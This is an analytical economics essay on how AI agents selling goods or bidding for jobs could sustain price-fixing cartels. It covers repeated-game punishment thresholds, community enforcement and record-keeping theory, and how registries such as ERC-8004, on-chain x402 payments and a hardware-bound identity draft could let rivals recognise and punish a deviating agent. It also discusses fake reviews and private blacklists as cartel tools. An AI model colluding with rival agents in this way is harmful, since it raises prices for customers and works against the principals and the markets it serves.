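# Identity and reputation registries for AI agents as a means of enforcing collusion

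## How the threat of punishment sustains a cartel

Collusion is an arrangement in which rivals hold back from competing, at the expense of customers or other third parties, because each expects punishment if it competes. For example, three AI agents might sell the same phone charger on an online marketplace, each for a different shop. The charger costs every shop $10. All three agents list it at $20 and together they sell 300 a week, so each shop makes $1,000. If one agent drops its price to $19.90, nearly every order goes to its listing, and its shop makes close to $3,000 that week while the other two make almost nothing. The $20 price can last only if a cut leads to a loss later. Otherwise, every agent has reason to cut its price, and the price slides towards $10.

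An agent here is an AI system that sets prices, bids, buys or negotiates in a market on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or firm that it acts for and that keeps the profits. An agent identifier is a name or key that lets others tell that two actions came from the same agent. A registry is a shared database that issues or lists these identifiers and may attach records to them. A reputation score summarizes an agent's recorded conduct. Developers are building registries so that agents with no shared history can trust one another, but a cartel could use the same records to identify a member that broke its terms.

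AI agents already buy and sell for people. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots assistants can make purchases through any account a user lets them access. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Meta's Muse agreed a price with the buyer and arranged a pickup before the seller realised anyone was coming. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week market for employees' belongings in December 2025, agents acted for both buyers and sellers and closed 186 deals.

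### The repeated game

Economists treat the charger market as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice every period and can base each move on what they have seen so far. A player's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future matters to it. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, and a dollar in two periods is worth δ² dollars. If interest is the only reason to prefer money now, then δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. A chance that the market will disappear lowers δ.

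The simplest punishment is called grim trigger. All sellers keep to the collusive terms until one breaches them (a deviation), after which they all compete permanently. The threat is credible in the narrow sense that no seller can gain by charging more once the others price at cost.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work out how patient the sellers must be. Let n sellers offer an identical good at the same unit cost, and let Π be their total profit per period at the collusive price. A seller that complies earns its share for ever:

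Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller that undercuts by a hair takes the whole market, earns Π once, and earns nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor does not depend on the size of the market, but it rises with the number of sellers, from 0.50 for two to 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. Extra rivals make collusion harder to sustain because a seller that undercuts the others gains more sales and gives up a smaller share of the cartel's profit. In the charger market, each shop compares earning $1,000 a week forever with earning about $3,000 once, so collusion can hold if a dollar next week is worth at least 67 cents today.

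The $20 price is only one of many that could survive in this way. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it makes its best response to them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with showing that the threat of a permanent return to ordinary competition can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to that competition. Their own theorems also cover outcomes that need harsher punishments.

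The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it is a poor tool for predicting which one will occur. Patient charger agents could settle at $20, at $14, or at the competitive price. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to explain how an industry comes to coordinate on a particular collusive outcome, or on any collusive outcome at all. The threshold for δ is the point at which a cartel could hold together if its members had somehow reached an understanding.

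### When a cut may go untraced

Under grim trigger, as set out so far, every cut meets with punishment. Real deviators can hide. An agent might offer a private discount, or sell through a second account that nobody connects with the first. Suppose, then, that rivals trace a deviation and punish it only with probability q, and that collusion otherwise carries on as though nothing had happened. Write V for the value of complying, Π / (n(1 − δ)). A deviator now earns Π at once and, with probability 1 − q, goes back to enjoying V from the next period. Complying pays when

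V ≥ Π + δ(1 − q)V

Putting in the value of V and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (n − 1) / (n − 1 + q)

When tracing is certain (q = 1), this reduces to the earlier condition. For two sellers, the threshold rises from 0.50 at q = 1 to 0.67 at q = 0.5 and 0.83 at q = 0.2.

| Number of sellers | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

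The threshold depends only on the ratio of q to n − 1, so better tracing can make up for a larger number of rivals. If a registry raised q from 0.2 to 1, a cartel of six sellers would need the same patience as a cartel of two did before. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds an effect in the same direction using a different model, in which two AI sellers play grim trigger. Collusion in that model takes more patience when one seller has poorer access to its rival's prices.

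How much tracing matters in practice depends on how low δ is. In terms of the interest rate per period, R, the condition becomes R ≤ q/(n − 1). For an agent that reprices daily on behalf of a principal who borrows at 5% a year, R is about 0.014%. Ten such sellers could in principle collude even if q were only about 1 in 800. That figure should not be taken at face value, because it assumes that sellers would lose all their customers for months without reacting. But it shows that interest alone rarely breaks up a cartel whose members reprice often.

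The prospect of entry also lowers the weight of the future. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two sellers who face a probability μ, in each future period, that a newcomer will drive the price down to cost; the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ). Longer gaps between encounters have a similar effect. If two sellers compete only once every T periods, they need δ ≥ (1/2)^(1/T), which is about 0.84 for T = 4. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk because large, rare auctions make a price cut more tempting and delay the punishment. Tracing therefore matters most where sellers come and go or big contracts are far apart, and much less among a few permanent rivals who reprice every hour.

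### Price wars without names

Those permanent rivals may not need to know who deviated in order to punish it. If the three charger shops are the only ones in the market and all prices are public, two agents can see a listing at $19.90 and drop their prices to $10 without finding out whose it is. The price war hurts the deviator along with everyone else, as long as the deviator is still selling.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows that a cartel can hold even when its members cannot observe one another's behaviour. In the model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which falls when total output rises but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted total. If the price falls below it, all of them switch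 for a fixed time to the larger quantities they would produce under ordinary competition, then return to their restricted shares. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The cartel holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the gain from overproducing.

In this model's equilibrium, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that no one is to blame, but they fight because members would have no reason to comply if the cartel did not punish low prices.

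Collusion is harder to sustain when firms must punish without knowing whether anyone cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple model with two sellers, in which demand vanishes with probability μ in any period and a seller without customers cannot tell whether demand failed or its rival cut prices. Even if the price war that follows lasts forever, collusion requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)). That threshold is 0.50 when demand never fails and 0.63 when it fails one time in five. Once demand fails half the time, collusion is impossible however patient the sellers are. The firms in Green and Porter's model sell an undifferentiated good and control only its quantity, so when they suspect one member they have "no way of isolating it and punishing it differentially".

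The scheme is also harder to sustain as a market grows. With a hundred sellers, a general price war punishes ninety-nine compliant sellers for one seller's breach. If agents deal with a different partner each day, an agent that is cheated and retaliates against its next partner will usually punish one that did nothing wrong. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, notes that the standard repeated game suits a few sophisticated players with common information, whereas each player in a large population may observe its current partner well but know little about anyone else. Wolitzky also cautions that patience has to be judged against the number of players. The cartel condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n is equivalent to n(1 − δ) ≤ 1, so a discount factor that is high enough for three sellers can be far too low for a hundred.

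### Punishing only the deviator

Targeted punishment falls on the deviator and spares the others. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example from a European court case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which a group of shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the vessels of one targeted company. The charger agents could do something similar only if they knew which shop had deviated. They could then sell at $10 in the city where that shop finds most of its buyers and hold the price at $20 everywhere else.

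They would also need a reason to carry out the punishment, since selling at cost in that city earns them nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem with a three-stage scheme. Players start on the agreed terms. If one deviates, the others hold it to the lowest payoff they can force on it, for long enough to wipe out its gain. After that, everyone who took part in the punishment permanently receives a small bonus, and the deviator does not. A player that shirks its part in the punishment becomes the next target, and the punishment period restarts. If players are patient enough, the bonus outweighs what they lose by punishing.

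The bonus is possible only if the group can raise one player's payoff without raising everybody's. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample in which three players always receive the same payoff. Two of them acting together could hold the third to zero in any single round. Yet no credible scheme can keep the average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, because the punishers suffer as much as the target and can't be rewarded separately. A market-wide price war has much the same problem. To punish one seller, a cartel needs a way to hurt that seller alone, such as through its home territory or its supply of stock.

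The economist Dilip Abreu simplified such schemes in 1988. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the result formally and use it to model pricing algorithms that learn to retaliate. Abreu's "simple penal code" consists of one path of play for cooperation and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a single player j departs from whatever path is under way, everyone switches to the path reserved for j. The code holds together if, at every step and for every player,

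gain from deviating now ≤ value of staying on the current path − value of one's own punishment path

Abreu proved that if any credible strategies can sustain an outcome, a code of this kind can too. The group can forget the size of the breach, its date and all earlier offences. It has to remember only its place on the current path and, after a breach, the label j of the member responsible, which for AI agents can be an agent identifier.

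Grim trigger already leaves the deviator in the charger market with zero profit for good, so targeting does not make it any worse off, and the thresholds in the table stay the same. But in a permanent price war, the two honest shops also give up $1,000 a week each, and all three shops would be better off if they forgave the cut and went back to $20. An agent that foresees forgiveness has little to fear from cutting again. Targeting leaves the honest shops' profits mostly intact, which makes the threat easier to believe, and a mistaken punishment harms one seller instead of the whole market.

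### What an enforcer needs

To punish in this way, an enforcer has to recognise the deviator when it reappears, perhaps under a new listing or account. It also has to know what the deviator did, since a fall in the enforcer's own sales could equally come from a slow week or a rival's faster delivery. Finally, it must either meet the deviator again or reach others who will, and who can then punish the deviator even though it never harmed them.

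All of these have to hold at once, so q can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one. Suppose the charger agents recognise a returning rival nine times in ten but learn of a secret discount only three times in ten. Then q is at most 0.3, however reliable the identifiers are. A registry that improved recognition but recorded nothing about prices or deals would barely raise q.

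## How a shared record lets strangers punish a deviator

The three charger shops compete in the same market every week, so a shop that cuts its price soon faces the shops it undercut. In a larger market, a victim may not meet the deviator again for months, so quick punishment has to come from agents that the deviator never harmed. Economists call this community enforcement, and whether it works depends on what those agents can find out.

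### Twenty-one agents

Suppose that 21 agents bid for delivery jobs. In each period the agents pair up at random, and the two agents in a pair bid for the same jobs. If both keep to the collusive price, each earns 1. If one undercuts, it earns 2, and the other loses 1 because its vans stand idle. If both undercut, each earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent earns more by undercutting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do.

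Say that only the victim remembers an undercut, and that it competes against the deviator whenever they meet again. The deviator has 20 possible partners. In any later period it meets its victim with probability 1/20, and each such meeting costs it 1. Undercutting gains 1 today, so holding back pays when

δ/(1 − δ) × 1/20 ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 20/21 ≈ 0.952

Now let every agent look up what its partner has done before. Every later partner competes against the deviator, which loses 1 in every period. Holding back then pays when

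δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 0.5

(With an odd number of agents, one sits out each period. Allowing for that would raise the thresholds slightly, to 0.955 and 0.512.)

Word of a breach might also reach only some of the agents:

| Agents that learn of the undercut | Chance that the next partner knows | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the victim) | 0.05 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
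| 20 (everyone) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The middle rows are slightly too favourable to the cartel because they cover only one undercut, and an agent already on bad terms with half the market has less to lose by cheating the rest.

As the market grows from 101 agents to 1,001, the patience threshold for cooperation rises from 0.990 to 0.999 if only victims remember a deviation, but stays at 0.5 if everyone reads a shared record. Wolitzky states more generally that when all players see everything, the patience required for cooperation does not depend on the number of players.

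Agents that bid every day may easily meet a required discount factor of 0.999. At 5% interest a year, the victims' memories alone could sustain collusion in a market where each agent has about 7,000 possible partners. If a deviator also has a 1% chance of leaving the market each day, the limit falls to 99 partners, and a larger market would need a shared record.

### Punishment without names

Agents might be able to punish a deviator without a shared record. Michihiro Kandori studied this possibility in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), and Pei sets out the strategy in *Lecture 16* (2023). Each agent refrains from undercutting until it meets a partner that undercuts. From then on it undercuts everyone, its partners do the same, and competition spreads through the market. A deviator suffers even if it never meets its victim again, because it will eventually meet another agent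 that has started undercutting.

In a delivery market of 20 agents, the effects of one undercut would spread to nearly every agent within six or seven periods, and a rough calculation puts the minimum δ at about 0.85. Collusion therefore takes less patience than it would if it relied only on victims' memories, but more than it would with a public record. The time to full infection grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

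Agents may not want to spread the infection, though. An agent that has just met its first undercut will guess that very few others have seen one. If it doesn't undercut in turn, it could slow the collapse and earn the high price for longer. Kandori's equilibrium works only if holding back against an undercutter is costly enough, and Pei notes that in a big community the cost would have to be implausibly large. A single mistake also ends the collusion permanently.

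Glenn Ellison dealt with both problems in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After an undercut, a public random signal in each period can trigger an amnesty, and everyone then resumes holding back. This makes the punishment milder, and Ellison sets the probability of an amnesty so that an agent is indifferent between undercutting and holding back when no one has yet undercut. Once undercutting has begun to spread, one more undercutter makes less difference to how far it spreads, so an agent that has seen an undercut prefers to join in. Ellison also shows that patient agents don't need the random signal.

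Ellison's scheme survives occasional errors as long as they are rare across the whole market. If each agent undercuts by accident 1% of the time, 21 agents produce about one accident every five periods, while 10,000 agents produce about a hundred per period, so an amnesty would never last. The scheme also still punishes deviation with a general price war.

Kandori's paper also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises these labels systematically. An agent identifier with a record attached could serve as such a label.

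### A private judge with a file

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how merchants who rarely met could trust one another. They begin with traders who know how everyone behaved in the last round. Each trader deals honestly unless its partner broke the rules in that round, in which case it cheats that partner once. The offender must deal honestly while being cheated, and is then back in good standing.

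In the delivery market, an offender gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 in the next period, when it receives −1 instead of 1. The rule therefore holds if δ ≥ 0.5, the same threshold as with permanent punishment, even though this punishment lasts only one period. At that level of patience, the offender will also accept its punishment, since resisting would only postpone it. The punisher has reason to act because cheating the offender is profitable and because a trader that spared an offender would become an offender itself.

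Milgrom and colleagues then remove the shared knowledge. In an extreme version of their model, no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can see what happened in other people's deals, so everyone always cheats. Honesty returns when they add a "law merchant", a private judge who keeps a file on the traders. Before a deal, a trader can pay a fee Q to learn whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats, the trader can appeal at a cost C, but only if it consulted the judge beforehand. The judge orders the cheater to pay damages J. Nobody can force the cheater to pay, but an unpaid judgment goes on file, and other traders will then refuse to deal honestly with the cheater.

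The system holds together when

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (gain from cheating) and f(C)

where f(J) is what it costs the cheater to hand over J. The left-hand side is the value of staying in business. Damages have to be low enough that a cheater would rather pay than lose its future trade, and high enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make an appeal worthwhile. In the delivery market, as long as appeals are cheap, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − Q). If a query costs half the profit on a deal, δ must be at least 0.67. If it costs a tenth, 0.53 is enough.

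The file can be very small, because a trader needs to know only whether its partner has an unpaid judgment, not the partner's history. Software can check such a file for almost nothing, so Q would hardly matter to AI agents. Finding out who cheated could still be expensive. The judge in the model always discovers this, whereas a cartel's judge would need evidence of the prices each agent had quoted.

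Milgrom and colleagues drew on the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant regions met to trade, for their model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, dispute this account of the fairs and find that public institutions enforced contracts there. The model's logic holds even if they are right. But a cartel cannot take a deviator to a public court, so it would have to rely entirely on private enforcement, and the most famous historical example of that is doubtful.

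### What a record has to contain

Suppose that agent A undercuts agent B. Agent C later meets A, looks up A's record, and undercuts A as punishment. If the registry lists only each agent's own actions, A and C now have the same entry, and the agents that C meets next cannot tell whether C was punishing or cheating.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) calls such records first-order. Let x be the present value of the future profits an agent loses when an undercut goes on its record. The agent will hold back against a compliant partner only if x is at least g, the gain from undercutting that partner. It will compete against an offender only if x is at most ℓ, the loss it avoids by competing. Both conditions can hold only if g ≤ ℓ.

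In the delivery market g and ℓ both equal 1, which leaves no margin. Many real markets would fail the test because g is large and ℓ is close to zero. An agent gains a lot by undercutting a rival whose price is high, while an agent that keeps its price high against a competing rival may lose only a sale that would have earned it little profit. Wolitzky reports that when g is greater than ℓ, first-order records cannot support any cooperation in which each agent strictly prefers to follow the rules. Clark and colleagues find that even when g is smaller than ℓ, full cooperation needs further conditions once records contain occasional errors.

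*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) avoids the problem by making every player always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Players then have no reason to refuse to punish, though they have no positive reason to punish either. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) points out that this result fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything, and repairs it by using communication between players.

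Adding how each partner behaved to the record solves the problem more firmly. Clark and colleagues call this a second-order record, and it does not need to include the partner's own history. If an agent undercut a partner who was holding back, it cheated. If both were competing, the agent may have been punishing its partner, because offenders in bad standing compete with everyone. Clark and colleagues show that when players are long-lived and errors are few, second-order records can support any outcome that gives players more than the others could hold them to, provided that bad standing eventually ends. They give eBay as an example of a first-order system. Airbnb offers a form of second-order information, because users can look up the feedback that a person's past partners received.

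First-order records are enough if punishers can use an action that would never tempt a cheat. Refusing to deal is one such action. An agent gains nothing by walking away from a partner it expects to keep to the agreement, so nobody would refuse to deal for profit and then claim it was punishment. A cartel could punish a deviator this way by keeping it out of joint bids or refusing to sell it stock. Bidding at cost might work similarly if the record showed actual prices, since a cheat would normally bid only slightly below the collusive price.

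A more detailed record can weaken punishment. Wolitzky describes work by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas on lenders who see a borrower's record for a fixed number of past periods. When a default is about to drop off the record, lenders have no reason to refuse the borrower, because its record will be clean by the next period. This effectively shortens the record by one period, and the same argument shortens it again until nothing is left. Lending recovers if lenders see only whether the borrower defaulted within the window, not when. A cartel's list could likewise work better if it showed only whether an agent had deviated within the window, without the date.

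### Rivals that never collude

All of these schemes assume that agents will collude if collusion is profitable. In 2020, Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky studied anonymous markets in which each agent has a small independent chance of being a committed defector, one that always competes. An AI agent might behave like this because its principal has told it to win every job. They showed that in a large enough market, average profits are close to the competitive level in every equilibrium, however patient the other agents are.

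Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of being a committed defector. The market will contain about ten defectors, give or take three. If an ordinary agent begins to undercut everyone, the market looks as though it has one more defector. The others cannot react strongly to that difference, because the number often varies that much by chance. So any ordinary agent can undercut with little consequence.

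Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, suggest that some people act in much this way. In their experiment, reputational information alone did not improve cooperation, and they estimated that some participants always defect.

Agents cannot sustain collusion just by recognising their partners if each pair meets rarely. Sugaya and Wolitzky later modelled agents who recognise their partners but get no news of other deals. Each agent learns one fact per period, so keeping track of everybody would take roughly as many periods as there are agents, and a punishment would then come too late to matter. Telling every agent about a few rivals picked at random does not help either.

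Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if partners can talk before they act, cooperation survives in groups where (1 − δ) × log N is small, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of agents. Without talk, cooperation fails once (1 − δ) × N is large. With δ = 0.99 and 10,000 agents, the first quantity is about 0.09 and the second is 100. Partners could use their conversations to share the standing of everyone else in the market. A searchable record is more efficient because an agent can look up only the rival it is about to face, and this information can sometimes support cooperation in a population of any size.

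*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome even when nobody can verify names. Members of two communities meet at random, and each announces a name. They then rely on what the paper calls signatures. For example, Jack and Jill agree that at certain meetings each will make a move that depends on what happened between them last time. An impostor who claims to be Jack does not know what happened, and so may make the wrong move. If so, Jill knows that someone has lied, but not who, and punishes every member of Jack's community.

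Only the victim punishes, and Deb arranges the strategies so that the victim loses nothing by doing so. The idea has a medieval precedent in the community responsibility system, which let courts confiscate any villager's property if another villager defaulted on a loan.

The two results differ because their assumptions do. Deb fixes the size of the communities and assumes that every player is rational and as patient as the scheme requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky let the population grow and include agents that never cooperate. Such an agent would disrupt Deb's scheme too, because it would make the same move whatever had happened before, eventually give a wrong signature, and turn its victims against its whole community. In an open market with thousands of agents, some of which will always bid to win, Sugaya and Wolitzky's pessimistic result seems closer to reality. Deb's scheme better fits a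 market with a few stable groups. If most agents came from a handful of suppliers, for instance, a victim could hold all of one supplier's agents responsible for an undercut.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

An agent with a bad record might take a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse this possibility in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. A pseudonym is an identifier that does not reveal its holder's legal identity, and in their model anyone can get a new one for free. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the delivery market. In each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can see the history of every name but cannot tell a newcomer from an offender who has taken a new name.

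If names were permanent, punishing offenders individually would be enough for full cooperation. But if players can change names freely, one could cheat, take a new name, and be treated as a newcomer. Everyone could respond to any defection by defecting permanently, but then a single malicious player or typing mistake would end cooperation altogether.

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers should "pay their dues" instead. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. Ignoring errors, the established player has to do so with probability

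1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

in a large population. If 5% of players leave each period, that is 54% of the time. A newcomer then gives up about 1 in its first period, which is what a cheat gains from one defection. Changing names no longer pays.

The loss to the community averages α/(2 − α) per player per period, or about 2.6% of the full cooperative payoff when α is 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium can do significantly better. Newcomers have to suffer even though most of them have done nothing wrong. The dues can take many forms. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices until they build up a record.

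A cartel whose members could change names freely would face the same problem. If it gave every newcomer a full share of the collusive profit, a member could undercut the others and come back as a newcomer. Entry would therefore have to cost at least as much as a deviation gains. In the charger market, a shop that undercuts gains about $2,000 in a week, so a new shop would have to give up at least two weeks of collusive profit before the others treated it as a member.

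Entrants would bear this cost, and customers might see little benefit from it. A newcomer that accepted the terms would keep its price at $20 while an established shop took the orders at $19.90. If it refused and competed, it would look like a deviator, and everyone else would compete against it. If that prospect kept out entrants that would have broken the cartel, the cartel would also become more stable. In the two-seller entry model of Ivaldi and colleagues, cutting the chance of such an entry from 20% to 5% per period lowers the minimum δ from 0.56 to 0.51.

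Lasting identifiers would remove the reason for dues. A genuine newcomer could show that it was not an old member under a new identity, so the cartel could admit it on full terms. That would help entrants willing to collude, but customers would face a larger cartel that was better able to punish deviators.

Agents could also keep their names but tamper with their records. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that players who can erase individual entries will almost never cooperate if they live long enough. A player that can delete its latest entry can always keep its previous record, so the value of its record never has to fall. Cooperating requires a sacrifice, so the player does it only when it raises that value by some minimum amount. Because the value has an upper limit, the player cooperates only a limited number of times, even in a very long life. A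 similar argument applies if players can add entries and the record sometimes contains errors.

Friedman and Resnick's players can erase their record only in full, by giving up their name, and dues can deter that. Selective deletion is harder to deter because a player can drop its one bad entry and keep a long list of good ones. Preventing members from editing the record may therefore matter as much to a cartel as preventing them from changing their names.

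### Whose norm a score enforces

The theory assumes that the record shows breaches of whatever rule the players want to enforce, but customers' ratings of a delivery agent show how well it delivers parcels. An agent that undercuts the collusive price and arrives on time will please its customer, so its reputation score will stay the same or improve. Its rivals can't tell from the score that it broke the cartel's terms.

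A cartel could try to use the ratings to punish a deviator by having its members pose as customers and leave bad reviews. Honest customers might then avoid the deviator, unknowingly carrying out the cartel's punishment. People have used ratings to punish conduct that the ratings were not meant to measure. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007 that found strong evidence of sellers retaliating against buyers who had rated them badly, though no cartel was involved. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings. Where only buyers can leave reviews, a cartel member would have to buy from the deviator to post each false one. False reviews would also make the score less useful to the cartel, because members could no longer tell whether an agent had a low rating for undercutting them or for delivering late.

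A separate, private list of agents that had broken the cartel's terms would be more precise. Members could sort it by the identifiers in the public registry, so that all of them could recognise a deviator, and check it before each bid. As in the law merchant's file, they would need only one flag for each accused agent.

Members would need a reason to make honest accusations. Under the one-period punishment that Milgrom and colleagues describe, whoever punishes an offender profits, so an agent might accuse an innocent rival to undercut it with the cartel's approval. Wolitzky cites work by Nageeb Ali and David Miller showing that temporary exclusion can induce members to report truthfully on one another, while permanent exclusion cannot. The keeper of the list could also abuse its position. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they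 pay bribes.

Accusations would matter much less if the public record included the price of every job. Any member could then compare an agent's past prices with the collusive price and identify a deviator for itself.

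## What agent registries record and how well their identifiers hold

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. People and agents use a blockchain through wallets, each with a public address and a secret key for signing transactions. Anyone can see many of the payments that registered agents receive, although the standard does not require agents to publish the price of every job.

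### How an agent registers and collects feedback

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required both customers and sellers to register, and kept the feedback itself off the blockchain. A later version let unregistered customers post scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain if the agent had signed a permission. The current version, live since January 2026, does not require that permission.

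QuickNode's technical guide *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) describes how a principal registers an agent by sending one transaction to a contract, which is a program on the blockchain. The contract creates a token whose unique number serves as the agent's identifier. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and services, including the web addresses where others can call it. The owner can replace this file at any time, though the old pointers stay in the blockchain's history. The contract also stores the address of the wallet that the agent signs with, which can differ from the owner's. No step requires a legal name, so the identifier is a pseudonym, and one wallet can register many agents.

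Anyone with a wallet can then post feedback on the agent, except its owner and any operators the owner has approved. Reviewers do not need to have bought anything. According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), each record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a numerical value, labels for what the value measures, and sometimes a link to a longer report. Reviewers can revoke their own records, but the originals stay visible. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* gives example values, including a rating of 87 out of 100, a trading yield of −3.2% and revenue of $560.

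An owner can sell the token, and the buyer takes over the agent together with its feedback history, as in an example QuickNode gives. The contract erases the old signing wallet on transfer, so the new owner has to authorise another. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8217, would make sales harder to spot by attaching an agent's registration to another token, such as a character from a collection. Whoever bought that token would control the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record would not change.

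A cartel would have to decide whether a punishment continues after the punished agent's token is sold. If it ends, a deviator can fake a sale by moving its token to another of its own wallets. If it continues, an innocent buyer may suffer for the seller's undercutting. Continuing the punishment would still deter some deviations, since a buyer who checked the record would pay less for a token under punishment.

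The owner can also abandon the token and register again. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that posting feedback typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, a cheaper blockchain. In ChaosChain's benchmarks, registering takes a fifth to two-thirds more computation than posting feedback. A new identity should therefore cost less than 10 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on Base, while a charger shop gains about $2,000 from a week of undercutting.

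### What a rival could learn

An ERC-8004 identifier lets rivals recognise any agent that keeps its token and wallet. Prices are harder to find because ratings seldom include them. An agent's file may contain a price list, but a cartel member would be unlikely to list a secret discount there.

Some agents take payment through x402, in which the seller's server answers a request for service with a price and the customer's agent sends back a signed payment. The payment settles on the blockchain, where anyone can see the payer, the recipient and the amount. Customers pay per request, so the amount is often the price of a single job. A rival that knew what the customer had bought could detect a private discount, though it would miss payments by card or bank transfer. Honest users may not want this exposure either, and *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a way to reduce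 it.

Researchers often cannot tie a payment to a particular agent. Xiong and colleagues could do so only when the money went straight to a wallet that a single agent had declared. Several agents may share a wallet, and other payments pass through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a platform from Virtuals Protocol that holds the customer's money until the provider has done the work. Its public records show each job's customer, provider, budget and amount released, but none of the provider addresses in the data matched a wallet that an ERC-8004 agent had declared.

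A delivery agent's rivals could therefore watch one address take job after job at $8 without learning which registered agent was using it. They might not need to know, because the address is itself an identifier for as long as the provider keeps it, and rivals could punish whoever was using it the next time they bid against that address.

Few agents can be traced from one blockchain to another. Of the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues counted, 629 (0.4%) declared a registration on two or more main networks, and nobody verifies these declarations. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains to a single identity that its owner could not sell.

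A single blockchain can host several markets. An agent could sell both deliveries and storage on Base under one identifier, and a rival in both markets would recognise it without any link between blockchains.

### Tying an identity to a device

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes a registry that makes it harder to create multiple identities. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It was still in progress and was due to expire on 31 October 2026.

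Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that the manufacturer installed and nobody can copy. An agent enrols by proving access to such a key. A registrar checks the proof, and a registry operator makes sure that no other identity uses the same chip, so someone who wants 100 identities at this level of trust needs 100 devices. Agents without suitable hardware can still enrol, but at a lower trust level. Identities are permanent and non-transferable, although an owner could presumably sell the device.

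Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves reputation scores to separate services. Rivals could use the identity to recognise an agent across email, web services and direct dealings between agents. They could not learn the agent's prices from the registry, so a cartel would have to add its own list of agents that deviate.

Hardware keys are better at preventing someone from creating many fake agents than at preventing one agent from starting over under a new identity. Suppose a security key costs $50. A thousand fake reviewers would then cost $50,000, but a charger shop that has just undercut the others could start over for $50. Rivals would still have reason to treat newcomers worse until they had built a reputation.

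| Question for an enforcer | ERC-8004 | Agent Commerce Protocol | Drake's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival recognise the agent? | Yes, if it keeps its token and wallet | Yes, if it keeps its payment address | Yes, if it keeps its device |
| Can a rival see its dealings and prices? | Ratings and some payments | The parties and amount for each job | No |
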